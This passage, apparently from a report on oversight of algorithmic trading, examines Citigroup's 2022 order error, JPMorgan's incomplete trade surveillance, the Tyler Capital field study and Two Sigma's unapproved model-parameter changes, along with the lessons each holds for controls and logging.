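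Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined the firm's German affiliate €12.975 million (BaFin, *Announcement Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Sims and Hübner reported that this was the largest penalty BaFin's consumer protection division had ever imposed. Nasdaq's exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki added fines of SEK 6 million and €350,000. The British fines alone came to about $78 million, more than the $48 million the firm lost on the trades.

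Citigroup made its most urgent fixes within 11 days. It cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price-move threshold to 5 percent, and applied the 95 percent limit on average daily volume to orders that used CitiSmart's algorithms. On 13 May it added a hard block to the European version of PTE for baskets above $4 billion.

That basket limit would easily have stopped the error of 2 May, but only because each unit of the index was expensive. If a unit had cost $50, the same error would have produced a basket worth $2.9 billion, below the limit and twice what Citigroup actually sold. The firm would then have depended on its other limits and on the trader's response to a soft block.

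All of these repairs changed automatic limits. Neither notice gives a date for filling the vacant monitoring post, changing HALO's filter or replacing the "general understanding" about cover with a written arrangement. In July 2022 the PRA ordered an independent review of Citigroup's equity trading controls. When the PRA published its notice in 2024, Citigroup still expected the remaining repairs to take until the end of 2025.

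### Did the monitoring staff matter?

One can read the incident as evidence that monitoring staff add little. Two teams were on duty, and neither stopped any orders. Software stopped most of the basket, and the trader who had made the mistake stopped the rest. In 2021 the exchange noticed the fault. Citigroup employed people specifically to catch such errors, but one number in PTE's settings would have protected it better.

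If somebody had read the alerts and called the trader at 08:58, and the trader had taken three and a half minutes to cancel, as they did after 09:07, Citigroup would have sold about $490 million of shares instead of $1.4 billion, based on the average rate of selling. It might have saved about $31 million, if its loss was proportional to its sales. But European prices fell within the first five minutes, so the call would not have prevented much of the disruption to other investors.

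The opposite reading is that these staff never had a fair chance to do the job. The desk that knew the internal order flow was away, and its replacement had other work and only an informal duty to cover. The alerts did not add up the orders, and HALO hid most of the suspensions. Research on attention gives reason to expect people to miss alerts in such conditions. The trader, by contrast, recognised the problem as soon as they saw one figure that differed sharply from what they expected. That suggests people can quickly detect an error when the screen shows the relevant number and they know roughly what it should be.

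This defence has a weakness, because after any failure someone can name a resource the staff lacked. Holidays, vacancies and busy mornings are also normal. If monitoring works only when every desk is fully staffed and the market is calm, it protects a firm less than the organisation chart implies. More staff would not have solved every problem here either. The risk and controls team was on duty and clearly responsible for monitoring, but it needed an unfiltered view of the alerts and a faster way to reach someone who could act.

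Automatic limits also depend on people to set them up and review them, though less visibly. Nobody at Citigroup copied the New York block to London, or asked whether a threshold set for the pandemic still made sense two years later, until after the accident. For an error this large, a basket limit is clearly better than a person watching a screen, and the incident is good evidence for installing one first.

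It is much weaker evidence for removing the monitoring teams, because it doesn't show what a properly organised team would have done. The 2021 fault is a reason to keep a team, provided the team has some information that doesn't come from the controls it is checking. Citigroup could have compared the number of child orders leaving its router with the number it expected, using the exchange's records if necessary. An alert based on that comparison would have kept working after the duplicate check failed.

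## JPMorgan's surveillance gap: when the logs are incomplete

In June 2021, while connecting the bank to a new exchange, JPMorgan staff discovered that its trade surveillance had been missing orders on other markets. Some of the gaps went back to at least 2014. On one American futures exchange, the surveillance software had received less than 1 percent of the order messages it was supposed to search for misconduct.

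Three US regulators penalised JPMorgan in 2024: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024) gives the fullest account of the gap. JPMorgan's securities arm admitted the CFTC's findings on the size and causes of the gap, which makes them firmer than most findings in enforcement cases. Knight, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch settled without admitting anything.

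### Billions of messages, mostly from three clients

The gaps affected at least 30 trading venues around the world, which the regulators did not name. The gaps varied in size and duration. BankersOnline's *Fed fines JPMorgan Chase & Co. $98.2M for inadequate monitoring* (2024) reports that the Federal Reserve found failures "at various points in time" between 2014 and 2023, so the bank did not necessarily lack surveillance on every affected venue for the whole period.

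Most of the missed orders were on one US futures exchange, which the CFTC calls DCM-1, and on some foreign exchanges open to American customers. On DCM-1, JPMorgan missed more than 99 percent of order messages from 2014 through 2021. The CFTC says only that there were "billions", but even two billion would be about a million every trading day.

JPMorgan told the CFTC that the missing messages on DCM-1 came largely from three big algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets a client trade on an exchange through the bank's membership, often without sending its orders through the bank's own trading systems. Banking Dive reported that JPMorgan had described the gaps as a fraction of its investment bank's total activity, but significant on one venue used by sponsored clients. A bank with a huge volume of trading can miss nearly everything on one exchange and still capture a high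 share of its total activity.

In September 2020, JPMorgan settled CFTC charges that included spoofing, the practice of misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. In the settlement, it told the CFTC that its systems now covered more than 40 futures and options exchanges and used three main types of alert for spoofing and similar conduct. JPMorgan says it did not know about the gaps at the time. The figure may still have been correct, because a bank can count an exchange as covered even when its software receives only one in a hundred of that exchange's messages.

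### The "golden source"

JPMorgan began using an outside supplier's system for futures surveillance around 2014. Some of the data were supposed to come directly from exchanges, but the bank did not configure certain feeds to capture every order and trade.

JPMorgan checked quarterly whether some of its surveillance data were complete. The check left out feeds that came directly from exchanges, because the bank assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data did not need testing. An exchange is the best authority on which orders it received, but a bank's software may not receive all of those records if the bank's own settings are wrong, as JPMorgan's were.

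ORX News, which records financial firms' operational losses, reports that JPMorgan identified the problem itself after the US government had asked about its trading processes. The CFTC mentions only the work on the new exchange. The two accounts are compatible, but if the government's questions prompted the discovery, the bank's own controls deserve less credit for it. In both accounts, the quarterly check did not reveal the gap.

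### $448 million in penalties, and the orders since lifted

In March 2024 the OCC fined JPMorgan $250 million and the Federal Reserve (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. The CFTC fined it another $200 million in May but let it offset $100 million of that with its payments to the other two regulators. JPMorgan's total was therefore about $448.2 million, almost as much as Knight lost in 2012, although none of the regulators accused JPMorgan of sending a faulty order.

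Under CFTC Regulation 166.3, a firm breaks the law by failing to supervise its business diligently, even if no misconduct results, so the CFTC did not have to show that anyone had manipulated a market either. In February 2024, JPMorgan said its review of the missed data was nearly complete and had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market, according to Banking Dive, though the bank had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

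The OCC's *Consent Order* required JPMorgan to keep a complete inventory of its trading venues and to compare their order and trade data with its own, automatically where possible. The bank also had to keep a version-controlled record of its data settings and check whether a change to one system would affect others. These requirements fit the cause of the gap well because the bank can use the inventory to identify which feeds it should have and the comparison to test whether they are complete.

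Both banking regulators also stopped JPMorgan from joining new venues without their consent. Barnes (2024) reports in *JP Morgan restricted from onboarding new venues and fined US$350 million* that the Federal Reserve wanted each request to describe the planned trading, the risks of misconduct and the surveillance that would cover them. The CFTC required an independent consultant to review the surveillance programme.

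The Federal Reserve ended its action against JPMorgan on 11 December 2025 (Price, 2025, *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan*). In its annual report for 2025, JPMorganChase listed only the OCC's order as a continuing obligation, although a year earlier it had listed all three regulators' actions. This suggests that it no longer had continuing obligations to the CFTC over the gaps.

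The OCC lifted its order on 30 March 2026. *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (OCC, 2026) states only that the bank's safety and legal compliance no longer required the earlier order. In February, the OCC (2026) had explained that it can end an order because a bank has met every requirement, because the remaining requirements have become outdated, or because it has moved them into a new order. The decision is reasonable evidence that supervisors were satisfied, but it does not show how complete JPMorgan's data now are.

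### What a usable trading log contains

Even a complete record of trades would have been little use against spoofing, because the misleading orders never trade. A usable log records every new order, change, cancellation and execution, and gives each order a number that links these messages. It also links each child order to the parent order it came from. Without that link, an investigator looking at Knight's records would have seen millions of what looked like ordinary purchases and sales, with no sign that the customers' orders had already been filled.

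The log should identify the client, the algorithm and its version, and the person responsible for it. Under sponsored access, the client's identity matters most because the bank's traders did not make the decisions. For an AI trading agent, the log would also have to include its prompts and actions.

Firms should also log changes to parameters, with the old and new values, the time, and the names of whoever made and approved the change. An investigator who had only Citigroup's orders of 2 May 2022 could not have learned that the firm had loosened its price-move threshold during the pandemic. Firms should log overrides in the same way, because an investigator who sees only the orders that reached the market cannot tell that someone lifted a block to let them through.

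All these records need timestamps from synchronised clocks. Suppose a trader places a large buy order on one exchange to push up the price, sells on a second exchange at 10:00:00.004, and cancels the buy order at 10:00:00.006. If the first exchange's clock runs three milliseconds slow, its log shows the cancellation at 10:00:00.003, before the sale. The evidence for spoofing then looks much weaker, because the trader appears to have cancelled the buy order before benefiting from it.

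### Record-keeping duties in Europe and the United States

MiFID II requires firms that use high-frequency techniques to keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancellations, executions and quotes. RTS 6 sets the format of these records and requires firms to keep them for five years. Both laws remain in force. A separate EU standard, which took effect in 2018, required high-frequency firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time. Clocks that accurate would be enough to put the cancellation and the sale in the right order.

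American record-keeping rules depend on the product. For futures, the CFTC's Regulation 1.31 generally requires firms to keep records for five years. For shares, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep records of individual orders for at least three years. In 2012 the SEC told exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that follows each order in shares and listed options from origin to cancellation or execution. The database did not cover futures, so it could not have exposed the gap on DCM-1. It also required brokers' clocks to be accurate only to within 50 milliseconds, a looser standard than the European one.

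Storing records does not ensure that anyone searches them. The CFTC charged JPMorgan with poor supervision, not with failing to keep records. In 2023 it had already penalised another broker, Advantage Futures, partly for not ensuring that customers' data went through surveillance. A firm that reconciles its trading logs with exchanges' records, as RTS 6 requires, could still load an incomplete copy into its surveillance software. To detect that gap, it has to compare the exchanges' records with the data that the software searches.

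### A completeness check

Suppose a bank trades on one exchange through three connections. At the end of the day, the exchange reports how many messages it received on each. The bank compares these figures with the counts in its own order system and in its surveillance database.

| Connection | Exchange's count | Bank's order system | Surveillance database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own desks | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
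| Clients using the bank's systems | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Clients with sponsored access | 992,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

If the bank compares only its two internal counts, they match exactly at 8,000 messages, because the sponsored clients' orders are missing from both systems. The exchange's count shows that the surveillance database lacks 99.2 percent of the messages, and the breakdown by connection shows where to look for the fault.

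Totals can match even when the records are wrong, for example if the database loses 500 messages and stores another 500 twice. The bank should also match individual order numbers and compare each type of message separately, since a feed that drops only cancellations would make spoofing very hard to find. It should start from a list of every venue where it can trade, because otherwise it may forget an exchange and never ask for its count.

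Small differences between the two records are normal. For example, a message sent just before midnight may fall on different days in each. The bank can allow for these, but it should treat a count of zero from an active connection as an emergency. A daily check would have found a gap like the one in the table on the day it began. JPMorgan's quarterly check could have found the bank's gap within about three months if it had included the exchange feeds.

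### Why an absence of alerts is ambiguous

As with Citigroup's duplicate-order check in 2021, a lack of surveillance alerts may mean either that the traders on a venue are behaving well or that the software is not receiving their orders.

An unusually low number of alerts can suggest that orders are missing from the logs. If trading like that in the table normally produces one alert per 100,000 messages, the sponsored clients' 992,000 messages should produce about ten a day. If alerts occur independently, the chance of getting none on a given day is about one in 20,000. But the bank needs past data to know the normal rate, and it has none for clients whose orders never reached the software, so reviewers will not notice that these clients' alerts are missing.

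The completeness check shows whether the data arrived, because it counts messages instead of alerts. If every message is there and the software still produces no alerts, its thresholds may be badly chosen. To test this, the bank can add an artificial example of spoofing to a test copy of the exchange's data, at the point where the data enter the bank, and see whether an alert reaches a reviewer. If the system passes both tests, good conduct is a much more likely explanation for the lack of alerts, though the software could still miss a kind of manipulation its designers did not think of.

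Filling a gap in the data also creates more alerts to review. At the same alert rate, the bank in the table would go from fewer than two alerts a month to ten a day. Some firms in the FCA's 2025 review already had too few people for the alerts they received, so a bank that adds the missing data without adding reviewers may just end up with a backlog of unreviewed alerts.

### Surveillance records and real-time data

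To stop a fault in progress, staff need to know the firm's current position, unfilled orders and message rate within seconds. They can usually manage without last month's cancellations, which surveillance staff do need but can wait until the next morning to get. RTS 6 accordingly sets different deadlines for the two kinds of alert. Even a perfect surveillance database would not have stopped Knight's router, though it would have helped the firm's investigators.

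The CFTC's findings concern surveillance after orders reached the market. An order can pass every pre-trade control and still be missing from the surveillance database, so the gap at JPMorgan does not show that its clients traded without limits.

People are also likely to notice missing data sooner in a real-time system than in a surveillance database. A missing execution makes the firm's recorded position wrong, and someone will probably find the error when the firm settles its trades. But when a surveillance database is missing a cancelled order, nobody loses money that day and no client complains. This may be why JPMorgan's gap lasted seven years, while Knight's staff noticed their problem within minutes.

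Some firms may want to use one copy of an exchange's data for both real-time monitoring and surveillance, which is cheaper and avoids discrepancies between the two systems. But one wrong setting can then remove the same orders from both, and comparing the systems will not reveal that the orders are missing.

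## Tyler Capital: a field study of oversight at a machine-learning trading firm

Regulators mostly publish detailed accounts of trading firms after something has gone wrong, so outsiders know more about failed oversight than about successful oversight. The sociologists Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London firm that once withdrew from a market because its staff could no longer monitor their own trading closely enough.

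### Access to a secretive business

Between September 2017 and December 2020, the sociologists Min and Borch, with four colleagues, conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions. Most of the interviews were with firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. At Tyler Capital, Min and Borch interviewed 18 people in 23 sessions, covering every team and rank. They visited three times for a couple of days each, sat in on management meetings and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports.

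Tyler Capital had about 50 staff. It traded its own money, mainly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and since 2014 it had used only machine-learning strategies. Its software derived these strategies from market data, whereas at most firms a person thinks of a strategy and programmers turn it into code.

This makes monitoring harder. The Citigroup trader recognised the mistake in 2022 because they knew roughly what the desk's position should be, but staff are less able to judge what to expect when no person designed the strategy. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) examines how one trading firm tried to explain the predictions of its neural network, a kind of model whose reasoning is very hard for people to follow. Borch's book *Trading Beyond Understanding* also focuses on this problem, in trading systems that are opaque even to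 the people who build them.

### The cable cut of February 2017

Tyler's trading software ran on a server inside the CME's data centre in Aurora, Illinois, while the staff who supervised it worked in London. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of their network provider's high-speed cables under the Atlantic, although the cables were placed far apart to prevent a single accident from damaging both.

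The software could keep trading because the server in Illinois was still connected to the exchange, but the London staff had lost the fast connection they used to watch and manage the software. After an automatic alert about the loss, they began the firm's prewritten incident procedure, with the head of trading in charge.

The head of trading worked with the firm's engineers, the network provider and the CME to find the cause and assess the effect on the business. The head of trading also switched on the CME's manual monitoring tool, but it was slightly slower than the lost connection. The head of trading decided that this was not good enough for supervising the machine-learning system and used the kill switch.

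Firms routinely use their kill switches when they face excessive losses, according to Min and Borch. Tyler had no such losses and used the switch only because it could not monitor its orders closely. RTS 6, which requires real-time monitoring, took effect 11 months later.

The connection returned after about 12 hours. Staff then checked the whole system and reconciled every order with what internal documents call extra vigilance, because an order might have traded while nobody in London could see it. They kept a backup network running for another 12 hours. Later they reviewed the cause of the outage and their response.

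Unlike Knight's staff, Tyler's acted on an alert, followed a written procedure and had one person in charge who could stop trading. They were also willing to stop without evidence that the software was making mistakes. The software apparently was not making any, so the incident does not show whether the people watching the system would have noticed a faulty order.

### Half an hour to use the switch

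Tyler took almost 30 minutes to use its kill switch. Min and Borch acknowledge that this is slow compared with trading systems that respond in microseconds, and point out that Knight Capital collapsed in 45 minutes. They think most firms would have reacted much faster to a critical fault. That is plausible, but staff who have lost their monitoring may not know that they have a critical fault. The danger during those 30 minutes depended on the automatic limits running in Illinois, which Min and Borch do not describe.

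Staff spent some of the time finding out what had cut the connection, but they did not need to know this before they stopped trading. Whether the cause was an anchor or a broken router, they could not watch their orders properly. A rule telling them to stop after, say, five minutes without fast monitoring would have prevented most of the delay.

Software could apply the same rule, but only if it checked the right connection. Clark and Ranjan (2012), in *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, distinguish a server's link to the exchange from its link to the firm's own screens. Many exchanges offer "cancel on disconnect", which deletes a firm's open orders if the first link fails. All nine trading firms they interviewed used it wherever they could. It would not have helped Tyler, whose server stayed connected to the exchange. Tyler needed a program in Illinois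 that cancelled orders when signals from London stopped arriving.

Min and Borch cite a more basic doubt from Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons. Scharre argues that people can make an organisation reliable, but they cannot intervene while a fully autonomous system is running, so the system itself would have to be highly reliable. He knows of no precedent for that. Min and Borch reply that good organisation can still stop incidents from escalating, provided the firm combines automatic responses with fast human ones.

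### A simulated crash and a mock lawsuit

In autumn 2018 Tyler hired a leading American law firm to run a simulated enforcement case. Staff first had to invent a market disaster that regulators might blame on them. In their scenario, Tyler's strategies interacted badly, built up large, aggressive positions and set off a market panic, and the firm's usual monitoring was also defective.

Staff could produce the disaster only by relaxing some controls and letting the trading system do things it was not normally allowed to do. The lawyers then questioned the firm about its operations and procedures, as a regulator would after a real crash.

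The law firm concluded that the protections around the trading system were "extremely strong", and Tyler formalised and strengthened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards. These changes are better evidence that the exercise was useful than the law firm's conclusion, because Tyler was paying the firm. Staff had to relax controls to make their scenario possible, which is mildly reassuring because it means the scenario could not have happened with every control in place, but this is not evidence about scenarios they did not think of.

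The exercise went well beyond the tests most rules require. Min and Borch think a firm could formally comply with MiFID II's loosely worded testing requirement while doing little for market stability. Tyler's chief technology officer told them the firm's approach was "What's the right thing to do? Let's codify it", rather than starting from the minimum requirement.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

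Min and Borch use the firm to revisit a dispute about whether good organisation can prevent disasters in complex technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their managers do. The book grew out of a study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Perrow looked for complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that operators did not expect and may not see or understand at the time. He also looked for tight coupling, where the output of one part feeds directly into the next, with so little slack that people have no time to step in. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest, and because people who trust it may take more risks. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including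 nuclear power in the United States.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations started from the opposite observation. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighters, which do dangerous work and have long records of avoiding disaster. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attributed such records to five habits:

- People look for small failures and report them.
- They are reluctant to accept simple explanations.
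- They pay close attention to day-to-day operations.
- They prepare to recover from trouble.
- In an incident, they let the person with the most relevant expertise decide, regardless of rank.

Min and Borch find all five habits in Tyler's response to the cable cut. Their evidence for the last habit is that the head of trading led the response instead of the firm's machine-learning experts. This is the weakest evidence of the five, because a head of trading also has high rank. A junior engineer stopping the system over a manager's objections would have been a much clearer example.

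Neither theory is easy to prove wrong. Followers of Perrow can say that a firm with ten accident-free years will still have an accident, and believers in high reliability can explain an accident at a well-regarded firm by saying that its management was worse than it looked. The Tyler study does not settle the dispute. Min and Borch think Perrow's theory describes the market as a whole, while high-reliability research offers individual firms a way to reduce their own risk.

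The case for applying Perrow's theory to markets is fairly strong. At the time of the study, the United States had 13 stock exchanges and more than 40 alternative venues, and trading programs on all of them responded to one another's orders. A change in the price of share-index futures in Illinois moved share prices in New Jersey within milliseconds. Research from 2012 and 2013 estimated that US markets had about 14 very small flash crashes a day. If that estimate is right, accidents are common, but most are so small that few people notice.

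Another weakness of applying high-reliability research to trading is that its model organisations are mostly public bodies, often without competitors, so they can put safety first without losing business to a faster rival. Trading firms face more competitive pressure. In the Chicago Fed interviews, most firms that had built their own systems left out some checks to gain speed. Tyler, by contrast, apparently chose to give up about 12 hours of trading in 2017 because its substitute monitoring was a little slow.

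### How careful firms can make a crash worse

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the value of US shares fell by about $1 trillion in less than half an hour, mostly within five minutes, and then largely recovered. Min and Borch see the crash as evidence that precautions that protect one firm can destabilise the market when many firms take them at the same time.

According to the official account by CFTC and SEC staff, the crash began with a mutual fund's sale of 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion. The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume without regard to price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. It therefore tried to sell faster when others traded more. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If alarmed traders then pushed the volume up to 100,000,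 it would try to sell 9,000, even though the higher volume might reflect panic rather than willing buyers.

Meanwhile, for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities ran at least 5 to 20 seconds late, ForexLive (2010) reported. The private feeds that the exchange sold to fast traders had an average delay of only about 0.008 seconds. Many trading firms used the public feed to check the private one. When the two differed, their software stopped trading in case the data was wrong.

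That is a sensible precaution, and FIA now recommends something similar. But on 6 May the same exchange's delay triggered the precaution at many firms at once, and when they withdrew, fewer buyers were left for those who still wanted to sell.

Stop-loss orders, which may have deepened the fall after Citigroup's error in 2022, can produce a similar result. Suppose three firms hold a share priced at $100 and set their stops at $98, $97 and $96, and each firm's sale lowers the price by another dollar. If an ordinary sale takes the price to $98, it triggers the first stop, which lowers the price to $97 and triggers the second, and so on until the price reaches $95. Each firm limits its own loss, but together they turn a $2 fall into a $5 one. None of them could have foreseen this, because stop-loss orders stay hidden until they trigger.

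People also chose to pull back. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the reasons they gave the official investigators. Some feared bad data, or worried that exchanges would cancel one side of their trades, leaving them with an unwanted position. Others thought there might have been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

One firm told Clark and Ranjan that it stopped trading during the crash, checked the news, found nothing and switched its systems back on. Another said that traders who cannot calculate their risk will sell off their positions until they can. Selling off positions is worse for the market than stopping, because it adds sales as well as removing a possible buyer.

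How much of the crash these precautions caused is still disputed. The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that pauses triggered by data feeds did not play "a dominant role". Min and Borch follow other researchers who consider the feed problem a critical part of the event. The mechanism is convincing either way, but the Flash Crash does not establish how large its effect was.

Prices recovered after the CME stopped all trading in the futures for five seconds. Earlier pauses on the New York Stock Exchange had not helped, perhaps because orders could still go elsewhere. A firm that withdraws alone leaves the remaining sellers with a thinner market, whereas a pause by an exchange stops all selling there and gives possible buyers time to think. This is only one case, but it suggests that exchanges are better placed than individual firms to stop a market-wide fall.

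Tyler's response to the cable cut could have the same side effect. One medium-sized firm leaving a large futures market probably makes little difference, but a network provider's cables may serve many trading firms. If all of them stopped trading whenever they lost fast monitoring, one cut could take them out of the market together. A program that cancelled orders automatically would make them leave faster and closer together. Min and Borch do not report what other firms did that day.

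One possible remedy is to require market makers to stay in the market. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives required them to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and the CME's Amsterdam market excused them during extreme volatility, when other traders may need them most. Min and Borch suggest reconsidering such terms, but accept that a firm must still be able to use its kill switch in a case like the cable cut. Market makers would also want something in return for the risk, and one firm told Clark and Ranjan that any such obligations should come with privileges.

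The paradox has become more topical as AI trading spreads. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) warns that abruptly shutting off AI trading could leave hedges half complete, trigger demands for more collateral and remove most of the market's liquidity. Brunnermeier would keep a separate market for slower, simpler orders so that people could continue trading. The argument is openly speculative and concerns shutting off a whole class of traders, which is a much bigger step than one firm withdrawing.

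### Nine trading firms in 2012

All nine firms that Clark and Ranjan interviewed for the Chicago Fed already had a kill switch, usually a manual one. Depending on the firm, traders, risk staff or the chief operating officer could use it. Eight firms also had some kind of profit-and-loss limit that automatically stopped trading, but only about half checked that an order's price was within a set range.

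Two-thirds of these firms had encountered an out-of-control algorithm, but one of them was caught up in another firm's fault, so probably five had faults of their own. In one case a program failed to record confirmations of its sell orders and kept sending more. The firm's separate risk software detected the problem within seconds and shut down trading, faster than a committee following Tyler's procedure could have acted.

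The firm affected by another party's fault responded by adding a delay of five to ten seconds whenever its own orders filled too quickly. This limits the damage while people find out what is happening, and disrupts the market less than withdrawing completely.

One firm let only traders switch programs on, but various employees, including risk staff, could switch them off. This is sensible when a delay in stopping a program is expensive. Another firm made the head of each trading desk personally liable for breaches of risk limits, and had once charged a desk head for an entire loss. Desk heads got no share of any profit from a breach. Personal liability gives managers a strong reason to respect limits, but it may also encourage them to hide breaches, whereas high-reliability researchers want a culture in which people report small failures early.

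The Chicago Fed also found that sometimes nobody could see a firm's total exposure. Some trading firms could not add up their own risk across markets, and when a firm used several brokers and exchanges, each saw only part of its exposure. This supports the view that markets have the complex interactions Perrow described, because a dangerous position can build up without anyone seeing it.

These interviews took place before Knight's failure and the European monitoring rules. Comparing them with the later Tyler study does not show that the industry has improved, because the Tyler study covered different firms and chose one of them for close attention.

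### One willing firm

Tyler Capital let Min and Borch use its name, which is rare in this business. Its managers considered the firm a leader in risk management and hoped to set a standard for the industry. They had also promoted it in the trade press. In *Prop Shop Culture*, a WatersTechnology profile, the chief technology officer explains the importance of the firm's culture and its focus on machine learning. A firm with doubts about its controls would have been less likely to invite two sociologists in.

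Min and Borch checked what people told them against documents, their own observations and the accounts of colleagues at other levels, and concluded that the firm's commitment was genuine. Managers also shared incident reports, some of them unflattering. But the firm supplied nearly all of this evidence. The researchers first interviewed people there nine months after the cable cut, so they had to reconstruct the response from records and memories.

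They also believe that Tyler went further than most algorithmic trading firms, so it is a poor guide to normal practice. It may better show what a small firm can do when its owners have their own money at stake. A large bank would find it harder to assemble all the key people within half an hour.

The study does not compare Tyler's losses or incident rate with those of other firms. Careful procedures may have prevented expensive errors, or the trading system may have made few. To tell which, researchers would need records of faults and losses from many firms with different levels of oversight, including firms reluctant to be studied.

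## Two Sigma and model-risk practice: who may change a trading model

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, trades securities for its clients using forecasts from computer models. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC had found that one researcher changed some of these models without approval, and that the firm had known for years that numerous employees could change them. The altered models produced trades that looked normal, so the order limits and kill switches used to contain a runaway failure would have caught little.

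### A database that numerous employees could edit

A trading model consists of code and parameters, which are numbers that can make the same code produce cautious or aggressive forecasts. Two Sigma kept the parameters for some of its models in a database. Staff had warned that numerous employees had unrestricted access to it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). A researcher could therefore get a model approved and later alter its behaviour without changing the code.

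In its January 2025 order, the SEC found that employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019 but that the firm did not address it until August 2023. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings. It had already voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that were harmed. The $90 million also covered a separate breach, in which Two Sigma made departing employees declare that they had not filed complaints with government agencies.

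### The charges against Jian Wu

The evidence about what the researcher did is weaker because it comes from charges that no court has tested. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher, on 11 September 2025 (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). Prosecutors allege that Wu secretly changed his models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them. They also accuse him of testing models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and of making further changes to hide the earlier ones once the firm found out.

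The SEC sued Wu on the same day. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told Two Sigma that these models produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

A copied forecast can do harm even if it is accurate. Suppose a fund gives four models equal weight because it expects each to contribute different information. If the fourth model's forecast is secretly a copy of the first's, that one forecast determines half of the fund's position instead of a quarter, which is a bigger bet than anyone decided to make. This would explain the SEC's allegation that Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

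Some clients lost and others gained. The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* reports that Wu's models appeared to have earned $470 million, and that the unintended gains went partly to funds in which Two Sigma's employees invest. If the two figures are comparable, the alterations left the funds as a group about $300 million better off. A manager who watched only total profit would have missed the harm to some clients, who did not benefit from gains in other funds.

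They benefited Wu, who received about $23 million for 2022 after earning $2.8 million the year before. In a court filing in December 2023, he denied responsibility for the losses and blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls". He said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's findings against the firm support his complaint about weak controls, but they do not rebut the charge that he deceived the firm, because a researcher with free access to a parameter can still mislead an employer about what the model does.

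Wu also blamed a feud between Two Sigma's founders. The firm had disclosed in March 2023 that the feud was affecting employees' ability to do key engineering work. The feud may therefore have delayed the repair, but this is speculation.

Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. The SEC is seeking repayment of his gains, a civil penalty and a bar from working for investment advisers. No trial or judgment in either case had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

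### From inventory to retirement

Banks have a standard routine for managing models. Two Sigma is not a bank and did not have to follow it, but comparing its practice with the routine's steps shows where it lacked controls.

The routine begins with an inventory. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, asks banks to list every model in use, in development or retired, and to use the list to identify models that depend on one another. The entry for a trading model should also include the approved parameter values, because without them it is hard to prove later that someone changed a parameter.

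The bank then sorts its models into tiers by importance so it can examine the most important ones more often and more thoroughly. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance bases importance on a model's purpose and on how much business depends on its output. A bank that assesses models only one at a time can underestimate their combined risk. Fourteen models that each control 1 percent of a fund might all belong in the lowest tier, but if they copy the same forecast, that forecast controls 14 percent of the fund. Under the guidance, banks should therefore also assess risk in aggregate, including dependencies between models.

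Independent validation comes next, and includes checking that the code implements the model correctly. The PRA wants validators who took no part in development and have no stake in whether the model is approved, for example because they report to a different manager and are paid under different rules. At Two Sigma, validation before release could have exposed the misleading tests if the validators had chosen their own data, but it could not have caught parameter changes made after release.

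Restricting write access to the live model would have prevented the alteration. Researchers only need to read a live model's parameters and experiment on a copy, so a firm can limit write access to a small release team, or to software that acts only on an approved request.

A second person should approve each change after seeing the old and new values, the reason for the change and its effect on the model's forecasts. The database itself has to reject unapproved changes, because a written policy is not enough. At Citigroup, traders who did not know about the approval rule changed a trade-size limit hundreds of times. Urgent changes need a quicker route, perhaps with one approver and automatic expiry after a day, or staff will bypass the control.

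If Two Sigma could not restrict access quickly, it could have automatically compared the live parameters with the approved ones every night. This would have revealed Wu's first change within a day. If he is right that unapproved changes were common, his would not have stood out in the long list from the first comparison, but managers would still have learned that researchers were ignoring the approval process.

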